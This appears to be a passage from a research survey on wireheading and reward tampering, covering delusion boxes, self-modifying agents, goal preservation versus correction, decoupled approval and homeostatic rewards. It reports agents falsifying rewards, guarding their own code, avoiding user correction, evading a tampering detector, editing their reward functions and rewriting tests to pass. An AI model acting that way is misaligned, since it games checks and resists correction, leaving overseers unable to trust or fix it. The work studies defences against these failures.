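Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result for an agent that can always falsify its reward. (This behaviour is also called "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.) If falsifying always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r, each honest step earns the agent at least 1 − r less than falsifying would.

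They also trained two small language models on three tasks, including writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own work and received the grade as its reward. On summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The same model's accuracy reached about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward.

In another condition, the model still graded itself, but the grade didn't affect its reward. Its grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grades were the reward. So more than half of the inflation could have been ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounts for the rest. Inflation was only about 0.20 when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. The other model inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so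 a model that falsifies its reward doesn't always stop doing the task. These models could falsify their reward just by writing a high number, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have found a less obvious way.

### An agent drawn to noise

Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box only if the box can't produce random observations. The agent treats improbable observations as informative, so a box with a true random-number generator could keep it using the box indefinitely.

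*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with an online demonstration, shows the problem in a simulated grid. A tile next to the agent's starting point produced random observations. Two agents that sought improbable observations stayed to watch it and stopped exploring. Another agent, which sought observations that would change its beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) had already shown that this kind of agent doesn't treat noise as information.

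Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But most people who build an agent want it to do something other than learn. A knowledge-seeking agent in charge of a heating system might learn a lot about the boiler without keeping the house warm.

### Why a deluded agent would protect itself

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. They compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

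In the simplest case, the reward-seeking agent's code can either stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that always makes the box show a reward of 0. While the code is intact, the agent makes the box show 1. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's score is 1, so an agent that plans perfectly will behave the same way whether it maximizes the reward or the survival score.

Once the agent has the box, it can lose reward only by losing control of the box, so all its planning goes into preventing that. A simple thermostat warmed by a lamp leaves the heater off. A planning agent in the same position would have reason to guard the lamp, the power supply and its own code. It would care about the room's temperature only if the cold threatened one of them.

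This result depends on the agent falsifying its reward while receiving accurate information about danger. It also covers only an agent that already has a correct model of its environment, although Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same from one that learns. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice because the false observations that raise their scores also hide threats. A goal-seeking agent might make itself safe before turning on the box, for example by hiding from, negotiating with or eliminating whatever threatens it. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but surviving isn't enough because it scores only by learning.

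### The dogs in the kitchen

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) replied that an agent's score doesn't have to depend directly on its observations. A utility function is any rule that scores outcomes for an agent, with or without a reward signal. Hibbard's example was his wish for his dogs to be happy. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and he thought they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He judged their happiness from his mental model of the world, which he had built from past observations. A film of happy dogs wouldn't have changed his judgement, because he would have known it was a film.

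An agent with a model-based utility function first learns a model of its environment from its actions and their results. It then scores possible futures by what the model predicts will happen in the world. For example, a heating agent of this kind might consider putting a lamp beside the thermometer. Its model would predict a reading of 20 °C in a room still at 10 °C, so the plan would score badly.

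Hibbard worked through an example with a switch that the agent can see. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position. It can be certain of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it used the delusion box, it could no longer see the switch and would average 0.5. An agent scored on its observations, however, could make the box display its guesses and score 1 every time.

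The model-based agent avoids the box here because it needs to keep watching the switch. If the switch followed a fixed pattern, the agent could stop watching once it had learned the pattern, and using the box would then neither help nor hurt it.

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrated the idea with two examples instead of proving it for a broad class of agents. Designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. If they want the agent to keep a man called John Smith healthy, their description of him and his health has to match something in the model, and it might not.

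Replacing rewards with another utility function can leave an agent with no best plan. For this reason, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to utility functions other than total reward, requires them to be continuous. Suppose an agent can collect a single payment, worth 1 − 1/t if it collects at step t. Waiting from step 10 to step 100 raises the payment from 0.9 to 0.99, and waiting one more step always raises it further. But an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so there is no best time to collect.

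### When the model is wrong or unreadable

One objection to model-based agents is that they need an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail badly in much simpler ways than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

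An inaccurate model can also lead an agent to falsify its sensor by mistake. Suppose a heating agent finds that a switch raises its thermometer's reading. The switch controls a lamp beside the thermometer, but the agent's model treats it as a heater, so the agent turns on the lamp and predicts a warm room. A second thermometer across the room would let the agent correct the mistake, but it can't learn the difference from the first thermometer if a lamp and a heater affect the reading in the same way.

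Even an accurate model is not enough if the utility function can't use the information in it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. People judge the forecast footage, and the AI carries out the plan whose footage looks best to them. A plan that let a thief take the diamond could look good if it also made the camera show the diamond still in place. To forecast this footage correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering internally.

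The designers could train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault from the predictor's internal state, using simple cases where people are sure what happened. But two different reporters could do equally well in training. One would translate the predictor's internal state into human terms, while the other would work out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers would differ only when the tampering was good enough to fool people, and people can't provide reliable answers for those cases. If the utility function relied on the second reporter, the AI would score as well for fooling people as for protecting the diamond. Christiano and colleagues present this as an open problem, not as a proof that no reporter could work.

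*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) considers whether failed tampering would give an agent away. If an agent faked camera footage badly, for example, people might notice. A predictor should therefore assign some probability to evidence of a failed attempt whenever a plan involves tampering, and designers might be able to use that probability as a warning. Completely successful tampering would leave no such evidence, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether measurements can be set up so that failed attempts reliably do.

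### Tracing how an action reaches the reward

Everitt and colleagues looked for general conditions under which an agent would have no reason to tamper. They used causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions can affect its reward. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the quantities the agent maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what information the agent has when it decides.

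An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision, through that thing, to the reward. In the heated room, one chain runs from the heater to the room's temperature, then to the thermometer's reading, and then to the reward. If the agent can also control a lamp, a second chain runs from the lamp to the air around the sensor, then to the reading and the reward, bypassing the room's temperature.

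*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves this rule for diagrams with a single decision. If there is no chain, the agent has no such reason. A chain means only that it could have one, because the influence might be too weak or might not raise the reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) adds that the diagram has to show the full causal structure, because two diagrams can fit the same probabilities and still imply different things about what the agent has reason to control.

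Everitt and colleagues use a simulated grid to illustrate tampering. An agent in the grid pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The basic layout has one diamond and three rocks, with the goal area in the top right corner.

Another version has one diamond and one rock, and the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it. The reward function uses the same view and counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a false diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a false rock. Everitt and colleagues compare these to pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. The pictures move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

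The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with false diamonds and then walking to the goal area. In the diagram, two chains lead from the agent's actions to its view and then to the reward. One passes through the positions of the real diamond and rock, and the other passes through the taped pictures.

An agent can change what it sees without tampering, for example by turning its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it pushes the relationship between the view and the task-relevant facts outside the range the designer intended. This definition is reasonable, but it depends on how the designer sets the range. A range defined as "the camera shows whatever is in front of it" would allow the taped pictures.

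### Rewarding a history or a belief

A history-based reward depends on everything the agent has done and observed, not just on the latest observation. In the grid with false pictures, the designer could reward the agent only if it stepped up, moved right to push the diamond into the goal area, and then stopped. Visiting the tile that adds false diamonds would break this sequence, so the agent would get no reward for seeing them.

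Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward of this kind exists whenever some fixed plan reliably completes the task. The plan can depend on what the agent observes, but it can't involve random choices. When the environment is unpredictable or unknown, the observations usually need to contain some information about the task. But a designer who knows the right plan could program it directly instead of using a learning agent. A useful reward would have to be high when the agent succeeds by any of many routes, including ones the designer hadn't thought of, but not when false observations only make it look successful.

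A belief-based reward develops Hibbard's idea by using the agent's belief state, an internal summary of its history that it uses to predict future observations. Because the agent can remove the pictures from its lens, the real positions of the diamonds may affect what it sees later. To predict well, it has reason to keep track of those positions while the pictures cover its view. If the pictures were permanent and covered everything, the real positions would not affect later observations, and the belief state might not include them.

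Belief-based rewards work only if the observations reveal progress on the task at least some of the time. The reward function also has to interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the function misreads. Building an honest reporter for the vault involves the same difficulty. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's beliefs affect the world only through its actions.

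Learning can disrupt this arrangement by changing how the agent represents its beliefs. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the grid had changed. An agent that foresees this might try to keep its old model, even if the new one predicted better. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this incentive if it plans as though its present model will guide all its future actions.

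A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a history-based reward could in principle do anything a belief-based one could. The belief state is shorter but still contains everything the agent uses to plan.

### Sharing a sensor

When an agent and its reward function share a camera, covering the lens with pictures of diamonds may raise the reward now but lead to worse decisions later, because the agent has more trouble seeing where it is going. The diagram shows this as a chain from the observation to the agent's next action and then to a later reward. The agent therefore has some reason to keep the camera accurate.

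How much this protects the reward depends on whether the agent needs the part of the observation it would falsify. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it gives up nothing useful. An agent that has already reached the goal area may also have little left that it needs to see.

Industrial engineers give a shutdown system its own sensor so that false readings in the controller can't affect it. If an agent can reach both sensors, separating them may make the system less safe, because the agent can cover the reward function's camera and still see through its own. A separate sensor is safer only if the agent can't interfere with it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they try to remove the incentive to tamper.

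## Agents that can rewrite their own reward function

An agent that can edit its own program could change its goal, whereas an agent with a delusion box changes only what it sees. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and it uses the command to set its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. It then only has to stop anyone from changing the function back.

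Some versions of Super Mario have a bug like this, in which certain sequences of moves run arbitrary code from inside the game (Everitt et al., 2021). Whether the chess agent would use the command depends on how it values the future.

### Three ways to value the future

In the 2016 model, the agent's every action both does something in the world and sets the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current function or choose any other. No real agent has so much power over itself, but the exaggeration is useful because an agent that declines to use unlimited power to change its utility function would also decline to use a more limited version.

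The agent adds up the utility of all future steps, weighting each slightly less than the one before. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose the chess agent averages a reward of 0.5 a step when it plays properly, which adds up to 5. After the command it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose its real rewards would fall to 0.1 a step, which adds up to 1.

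| Agent | Scores future steps with | Expects to choose future moves with | Value of playing on | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either function | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present utility function | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The utility function it will have then | 5 | 1 |

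The hedonistic agent uses the command because it evaluates future positions with the utility function it will have then. The new function will give every position the model's maximum of 1 per step, so no other plan can do better. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving, like the agent with the delusion box, or it might not care whether anyone shut it down. Ordinary reinforcement learning has this weakness if it maximizes the reward given by whatever reward function the agent has at each later step.

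The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as it does now, whatever it does to its program, so it sees no difference between using the command and leaving it alone. The main danger is an accident, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock that damages its computer. Designers tend to build ignorant agents when they treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on.

The realistic agent predicts that it would play badly after the command. It judges those future games by its current reward function, so it refuses the command.

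### Why an agent would protect its goal

This argument is older than the chess example. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal, but only after it proves that the rewrite is useful according to its current goal. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued more generally that AI agents would try to preserve their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it.

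Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent keeps its utility function if nothing in the environment can read or alter its program and it changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The result depends largely on the second condition, however, which alone would stop an ignorant agent from changing itself, since such an agent is indifferent to doing so.

The theorem from 2016 doesn't need such a rule. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy (its way of choosing actions), every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. It may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, but not in a way that lowers its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues combine this with their results for the other two agents and conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees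 the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function.

Here, present-goal evaluation means judging every possible future by the agent's current goal, including futures in which that goal has changed. It isn't enough by itself, because the ignorant agent does it too.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to its program would do. A real agent would have to learn this, perhaps by making a bad change. Also, "harmless" here means harmless according to the original utility function, which could be a poor one.

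The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the sensor either, because its argument covers only changes to the reference. The chess agent's original utility is the latest reward it receives, so a realistic version would keep its utility function but could still hack the chess program to report wins.

### Tiles that switch the reward

Protecting a goal is only useful if the goal is right. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues described a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds in which it starts out wrong. At each step the agent receives

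reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area),

where D and R are each either 1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, which requires D = 1 and R = −1, but the grid starts with these values the wrong way round. Two tiles control the numbers, and stepping on either tile flips its number. A user stands directly below the agent's starting position. If the agent walks over the user's tile, both numbers take their intended values, but it can also go round.

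A standard learner, like the hedonistic agent, maximizes the reward it will receive, even if the reward function has been changed. It sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to 1 each and then collects both. With one of each in the goal area, its reward is 2 per step, whereas the total would be 0 under the starting values or the user's.

A present-goal agent that plans for later changes of goal instead goes round the user, leaves the two tiles alone and gathers rocks. It starts out valuing rocks, and it foresees that after meeting the user it would collect diamonds and keep rocks out of the goal area, which would be a bad outcome by its present goal.

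One kind of present-goal agent ignores the possibility that its reward function will change later. It plans as though it will always value rocks, even if it meets the user. The direct route to the rocks crosses the user's tile, and the agent has no reason to avoid it. When it crosses the tile, the user corrects its reward function, and from then on it gathers diamonds. If the correction came later, the agent might first push rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again.

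The agent's good behaviour depends partly on where the user stands. The agent doesn't avoid correction, but it doesn't seek it either. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks.

Both results for present-goal agents require that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if others can inspect the function. An agent might then replace it with a more cooperative one to win their trust, much as a negotiator might make a public promise.

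Both results also require the agent's current reward function to score what is in the grid, not what its reward function will be later. If the current function gave extra reward for having easily satisfied goals in future, the agent would have a reason to change it, even though it judged everything by that current function.

The agent that plans for later changes also needs the assumption that its reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise it might alter the function just to learn something useful from the user's reaction. The other agent avoids this problem if it plans as though it will never see its later reward functions.

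### When protecting the goal prevents correction

The realistic agent described in 2016 is the present-goal agent that plans for later changes to its goal. It avoids the chess command and bypasses the user for the same reason, because it foresees that a changed goal would make its future self pursue something it doesn't value now. People can sometimes justify lowering a goal by pointing to a higher-level one, but this agent has no higher-level goal by which to tell a correction from sabotage.

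Everitt and colleagues recognized this in 2016 and listed resistance to correction among the remaining problems. They gave two related examples. If designers let an agent's utility function change as it learns what they want, a realistic agent has a reason to change itself so that it stops learning. Designers may also make an agent try unpromising actions so that it discovers how the world works. These experiments usually lower its expected utility, so it has a reason to remove them from its program.

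The ignorant agent of 2016 values the future in the same way as the 2021 agent that ignores later changes to its goal. The researchers treated this indifference as a flaw in 2016 but as a possible virtue in 2021, because they had changed how they measured success. In 2016 they scored agents by their initial utility function and assumed it described what the designers wanted. By that standard a change of goal can never help, so an agent gains nothing by being indifferent to one. In 2021 they separated the reward function an agent has from the one its designers intended, and included a user who could correct the first to match the second. An agent that is indifferent to changes will let the user make that correction.

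The agent that ignores changes to its reward function will also let an accident change it. If one of the switching tiles lay on its shortest path, the agent would step on it. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers who aren't sure they wrote the reward function correctly have good reason to prefer the agent that ignores changes, at least while someone is watching who can repair the damage.

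They could also end up with either type without choosing it. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available actions afterward. SARSA, a related method, uses the actions the agent actually takes next. Earlier analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA may produce agents that plan for them.

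### Learning what the user intended

An agent might also treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent can't change what the user intended, so it gains nothing by altering its own estimate to make the task easier. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user first, because learning whether to gather rocks or diamonds is worth the trip, and then gathers diamonds. It would ignore corrections from a source it knew was unreliable.

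How the agent treats a correction depends heavily on how reliable it thinks the user is. Suppose it starts by thinking rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the goal, and that the user names the right one 90% of the time. When the user says diamonds, its confidence in diamonds rises to 90%. If it thought the user was right only half the time, its confidence would stay at 50% and it would have no reason to visit. If it thought the user was right 10% of the time, it would take the same correction as evidence for rocks.

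The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't check the user's answers against them to learn how reliable the user is. The designer has to supply an assumption about this instead. One proposal is to assume that users act more or less rationally to get the task done, but this wouldn't describe a user whom the agent had deceived. The agent could also go too far in seeking evidence, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

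Another design does not require specifying how reliable the user is. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then maximizes that function. Its actual actions cannot change what would have happened under that policy. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent has already learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds.

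This works only if corrections happen the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. For example, a user might see the agent damaging the floor and add a penalty for it. If the agent had stood still beside the user, it wouldn't have damaged the floor, so its imagined reward function might not include the penalty.

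Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues call learning processes like these "uninfluenceable", because the agent's actions don't change which reward function it should expect to infer. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining such a process with the agent that ignores later changes. The agent would learn what the user wants, but plan as though nobody would alter how it learns. It would then have no reason to resist if the user replaced a faulty learning process.

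### Storing the reward in movable blocks

These results describe ideal agents that plan perfectly. Testing trained agents was difficult because most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world without such a channel. Two blocks on the floor store the agent's reward as the distance between them in one direction. The simulator moves one block to record each new reward and uses the other as a base, but the agent can push, carry or throw both. The agent falsifies the next reading if it moves the first block, and every later reading if it moves the base block.

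The blocks can represent a falsified reward signal or an altered reward function. Kumar and colleagues note that the two are equivalent for a learner that receives the same rewards either way, just as a thermostat can respond identically to a false sensor reading and a lowered dial. They also let the blocks represent a person. An automated assistant that learns from its user's ratings might lower the user's standards, rather than its own, by encouraging the user to play addictive games, because someone who mainly wants to play games is easier to satisfy.

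In the main task, the agent collects apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking this apple ends the episode. An agent that learned from rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and ignored the blocks. A third agent was advised on the value of each possible action and always took the highest-valued one, without planning further ahead. It collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked up the block.

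Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by how much the stored number differs from the true one. They acknowledge that this measure can't distinguish an agent that moves a block to raise its reward from one that bumps into it by accident, so they compare each design with a baseline.

### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy in the same world. Their agents learn from a supervisor's approval of individual actions. Because the supervisor takes long-term consequences into account, the agent can choose the action with the highest approval, and so has no reason to look for future chances to tamper. But if a block is within reach, moving it can still raise the approval the agent receives for that action.

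With decoupled approval, the agent uses its policy to pick two actions independently. It carries out one of them, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives a reward of 1 for taking an apple and 0 for moving a block, but moving the block adds 10 to whatever answer the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes will receive 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to move the block. If a decoupled agent takes each action half the time, half of its answers will be 10 too high, whichever action it asks about. This raises the average answer for both actions by 5, to 6 for the apple and 5 for the block, so the apple still leads by 1.

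The method assumes that tampering raises all answers equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only the answers about themselves. If moving the block added 10 only to answers about moving the block, those answers would average 5, while answers about the apple would stay at 1. The apple would score higher only if the agent moved the block less than 10% of the time.

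The agents were trained with Q-learning and with policy gradients, a method that directly adjusts how likely an agent is to take each action. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how many points it really earned.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
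| Rewards stored in blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent whose rewards were out of reach had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that figure. Switching from ordinary rewards to approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

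The tampering detector shows that training against a detector can teach an agent to evade it. The detector, a neural network, penalized suspected tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was high enough. It caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent that had learned to tamper without it. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

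The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. People couldn't answer that many questions, and they might find it hard to judge an action the agent never carries out, since they wouldn't see its results.

### Present-goal evaluation in trained agents

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tested a version of present-goal evaluation on neural networks in 2026. The learner predicts the reward for each action. When a reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program trains two copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the learner's present estimates and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

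One test used a grid of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raised the reward for a rock to 10, although the designers still preferred diamonds. The learner first trained in a grid without the switch. Over 10 runs, it performed about as well as a learner trained on the true rewards, while an ordinary learner collected the false rewards. The check made training between 1.8 and 4.2 times slower in the study's simulated-robot tasks.

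A simpler method did equally well in this grid. The researchers froze the reward predictor after the first stage of training and kept training the rest of the agent on its predictions. The simpler method matched training on the true rewards in five of seven tasks, but failed badly in a task where a forbidden shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present, because the frozen predictor was inaccurate there. The full method succeeded in that task but became less reliable when the researchers changed the grid's appearance or layout after the first stage.

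No user could correct the reward in any of these tests, so the tests don't show how the method handles legitimate changes. Its design suggests that it would often resist them. If the program had first learned to value rocks, a correction towards diamonds would look much like the false reward from the switch, and the program would probably discard it. The researchers acknowledge that a poorly calibrated start can "entrench bad preferences".

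Accepting an interruption isn't good evidence that an agent is willing to be corrected. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a grid where the safe behaviour was to allow an interruption. One model scored very well, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

Language models have also rewritten their own reward functions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. Some models then edited their reward function directly without being trained to. They did this in fewer than 1% of trials on new tasks. Retraining them not to exploit tasks did not eliminate the behavior, nor did training them to be harmless. The review describes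 the training as artificial and leaves open whether models would do the same in ordinary use.

This is much easier for a model that has access to whatever scores it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers let coding models edit the tests that determined their reward, and the models learned to replace the checks with print statements that always passed. The researchers call the setup a stress test and note that removing a model's permission to edit its tests is generally simpler than their own remedy, which works on the model's internal representations.

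## A learning agent with a button that resets its needs

An agent with a delusion box can show itself the highest reward at every step, so the total it gains from tampering keeps growing. A designer might try to limit that total by modelling rewards on bodily needs, since food stops being rewarding once hunger has gone. Some researchers have proposed such rewards as a safer goal for artificial agents. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether the limit protects a standard learning program that had both a task to do and a button that set its needs to zero. The program nearly always failed to learn the task, even though doing it would have brought more reward than the button alone.

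### A reward with a ceiling

The reward comes from a theory of how animals learn to look after their bodies. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body by its internal state h, such as the amount of water or glucose it holds, and by a set-point h*. The deficit D(h), which they call the drive, measures how far the state is from the set-point. An action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the deficit:

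reward = D(h now) − D(h next).

A reward defined this way is called a homeostatic reward. If a hungry animal's deficit falls from 9 to 4 and then to 0, the rewards are 5 and 4, which add up to 9. If the deficit first rises to 16 and then falls to 0, the rewards are −7 and 16, which also add up to 9. Each deficit in between is subtracted once and added once, so the total is always the starting deficit minus the final one. A deficit can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting deficit. Getting hungry again doesn't raise this limit, because the new hunger brings a negative reward as large as the positive reward for relieving it.

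The same cancelling creates a problem, because an animal that let itself nearly starve before eating would earn as much reward as one that ate promptly. Keramati and Gutkin solve this by giving later rewards less weight. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, going straight from 9 to 0 still earns 9, but the detour through 16 earns only −7 + 0.9 × 16 = 7.4. They prove that an animal that discounts the future this way collects the most reward by keeping its discounted deficits as small as possible. They suggest this is why animals discount future rewards.

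An agent that plans ahead may still let one deficit grow for a while to reduce another. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give fever as an example. The extra heat is an error in body temperature, but it helps to clear the infection, which can reduce the total deficit over time. On this view, a feverish animal could be tolerating an error without having changed its target. The account explains why a fever might be useful but not how the brain produces one, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that PGE2 shifts the thresholds for shivering and sweating.

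### Sweetness without calories

Food takes time to digest, but eating is rewarding immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for the body, and computes the reward from the estimate:

reward = D(h) − D(h + estimated effect).

A food's actual effect on the body can differ from the effect an animal expects from its taste. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but contains no calories. On this account, animals want it because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will relieve their hunger.

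This kind of error also removes the ceiling on total reward. Suppose an animal is 3 units below its set-point and its deficit is the square of that distance, 9. A sip that tastes as if it supplies 1 unit gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5. The sip supplies nothing, so the deficit is still 9 and the next sip gives 5 again. Ten sips give 50. The ceiling of 9 applies only if the reward is computed from actual changes in the state. Keramati and Gutkin point out that experience can correct the estimate. Once the animal expects nothing from the sweetness, the sip gives no reward.

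They also discuss the reverse case, in which the body gets what it needs but the senses don't detect it. In an experiment from 1969, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, either to the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. The animals that could drink switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they had had enough. The animals with the tube never switched. Yet when the experimenters supplied some water by each route, the point at which the animals stopped depended on the total amount. The animals seem to have needed to sense the water to find it rewarding, but not to be sated by it.

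Very tasty food may also carry a bonus that has nothing to do with need. Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for such food. They show that if the deficit is a squared distance and each portion really supplies K units, the animal acts as if its set-point were T/(2K) higher, or as if it read its internal state as T/(2K) lower than it is. With K = 1 and T = 4, an animal at its set-point gets a reward of 0 − 1 + 4 = 3 for another portion. Without the bonus, an animal whose set-point is 2 units higher, or one that reads its state as 2 units too low, gets 4 − 1 = 3. All three keep eating, and an observer who saw only how much they ate couldn't tell a changed reference from a false reading, just as nobody can from a thermostat's heating alone.

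### Three needs in a grid

Metoyer gave a homeostatic reward to learners in MiniGrid, a collection of simple simulated grid worlds. In the main task, DoorKey, the learner has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, the second task, it has to unlock a door with a key and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The learner receives between 0.1 and 1 for success, with more for finishing sooner, and nothing for failure.

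The learner also has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and rises a little at every step. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode reduces the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key removes the need to grasp, and opening the door removes the need to open. The deficit is the sum of the squared needs. It starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the learner can get at most 0.75 in reward from its needs in one episode.

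One of MiniGrid's seven actions, "done", does nothing in these tasks. In half of the DoorKey comparison, Metoyer turned it into a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step gives the agent the whole 0.75 at once.

The learners used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Each run lasted 2 million steps and counted as solved if the learner succeeded in at least 90% of episodes towards the end. Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether the program rescaled the learning signal within each batch of experience (normalization).

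| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

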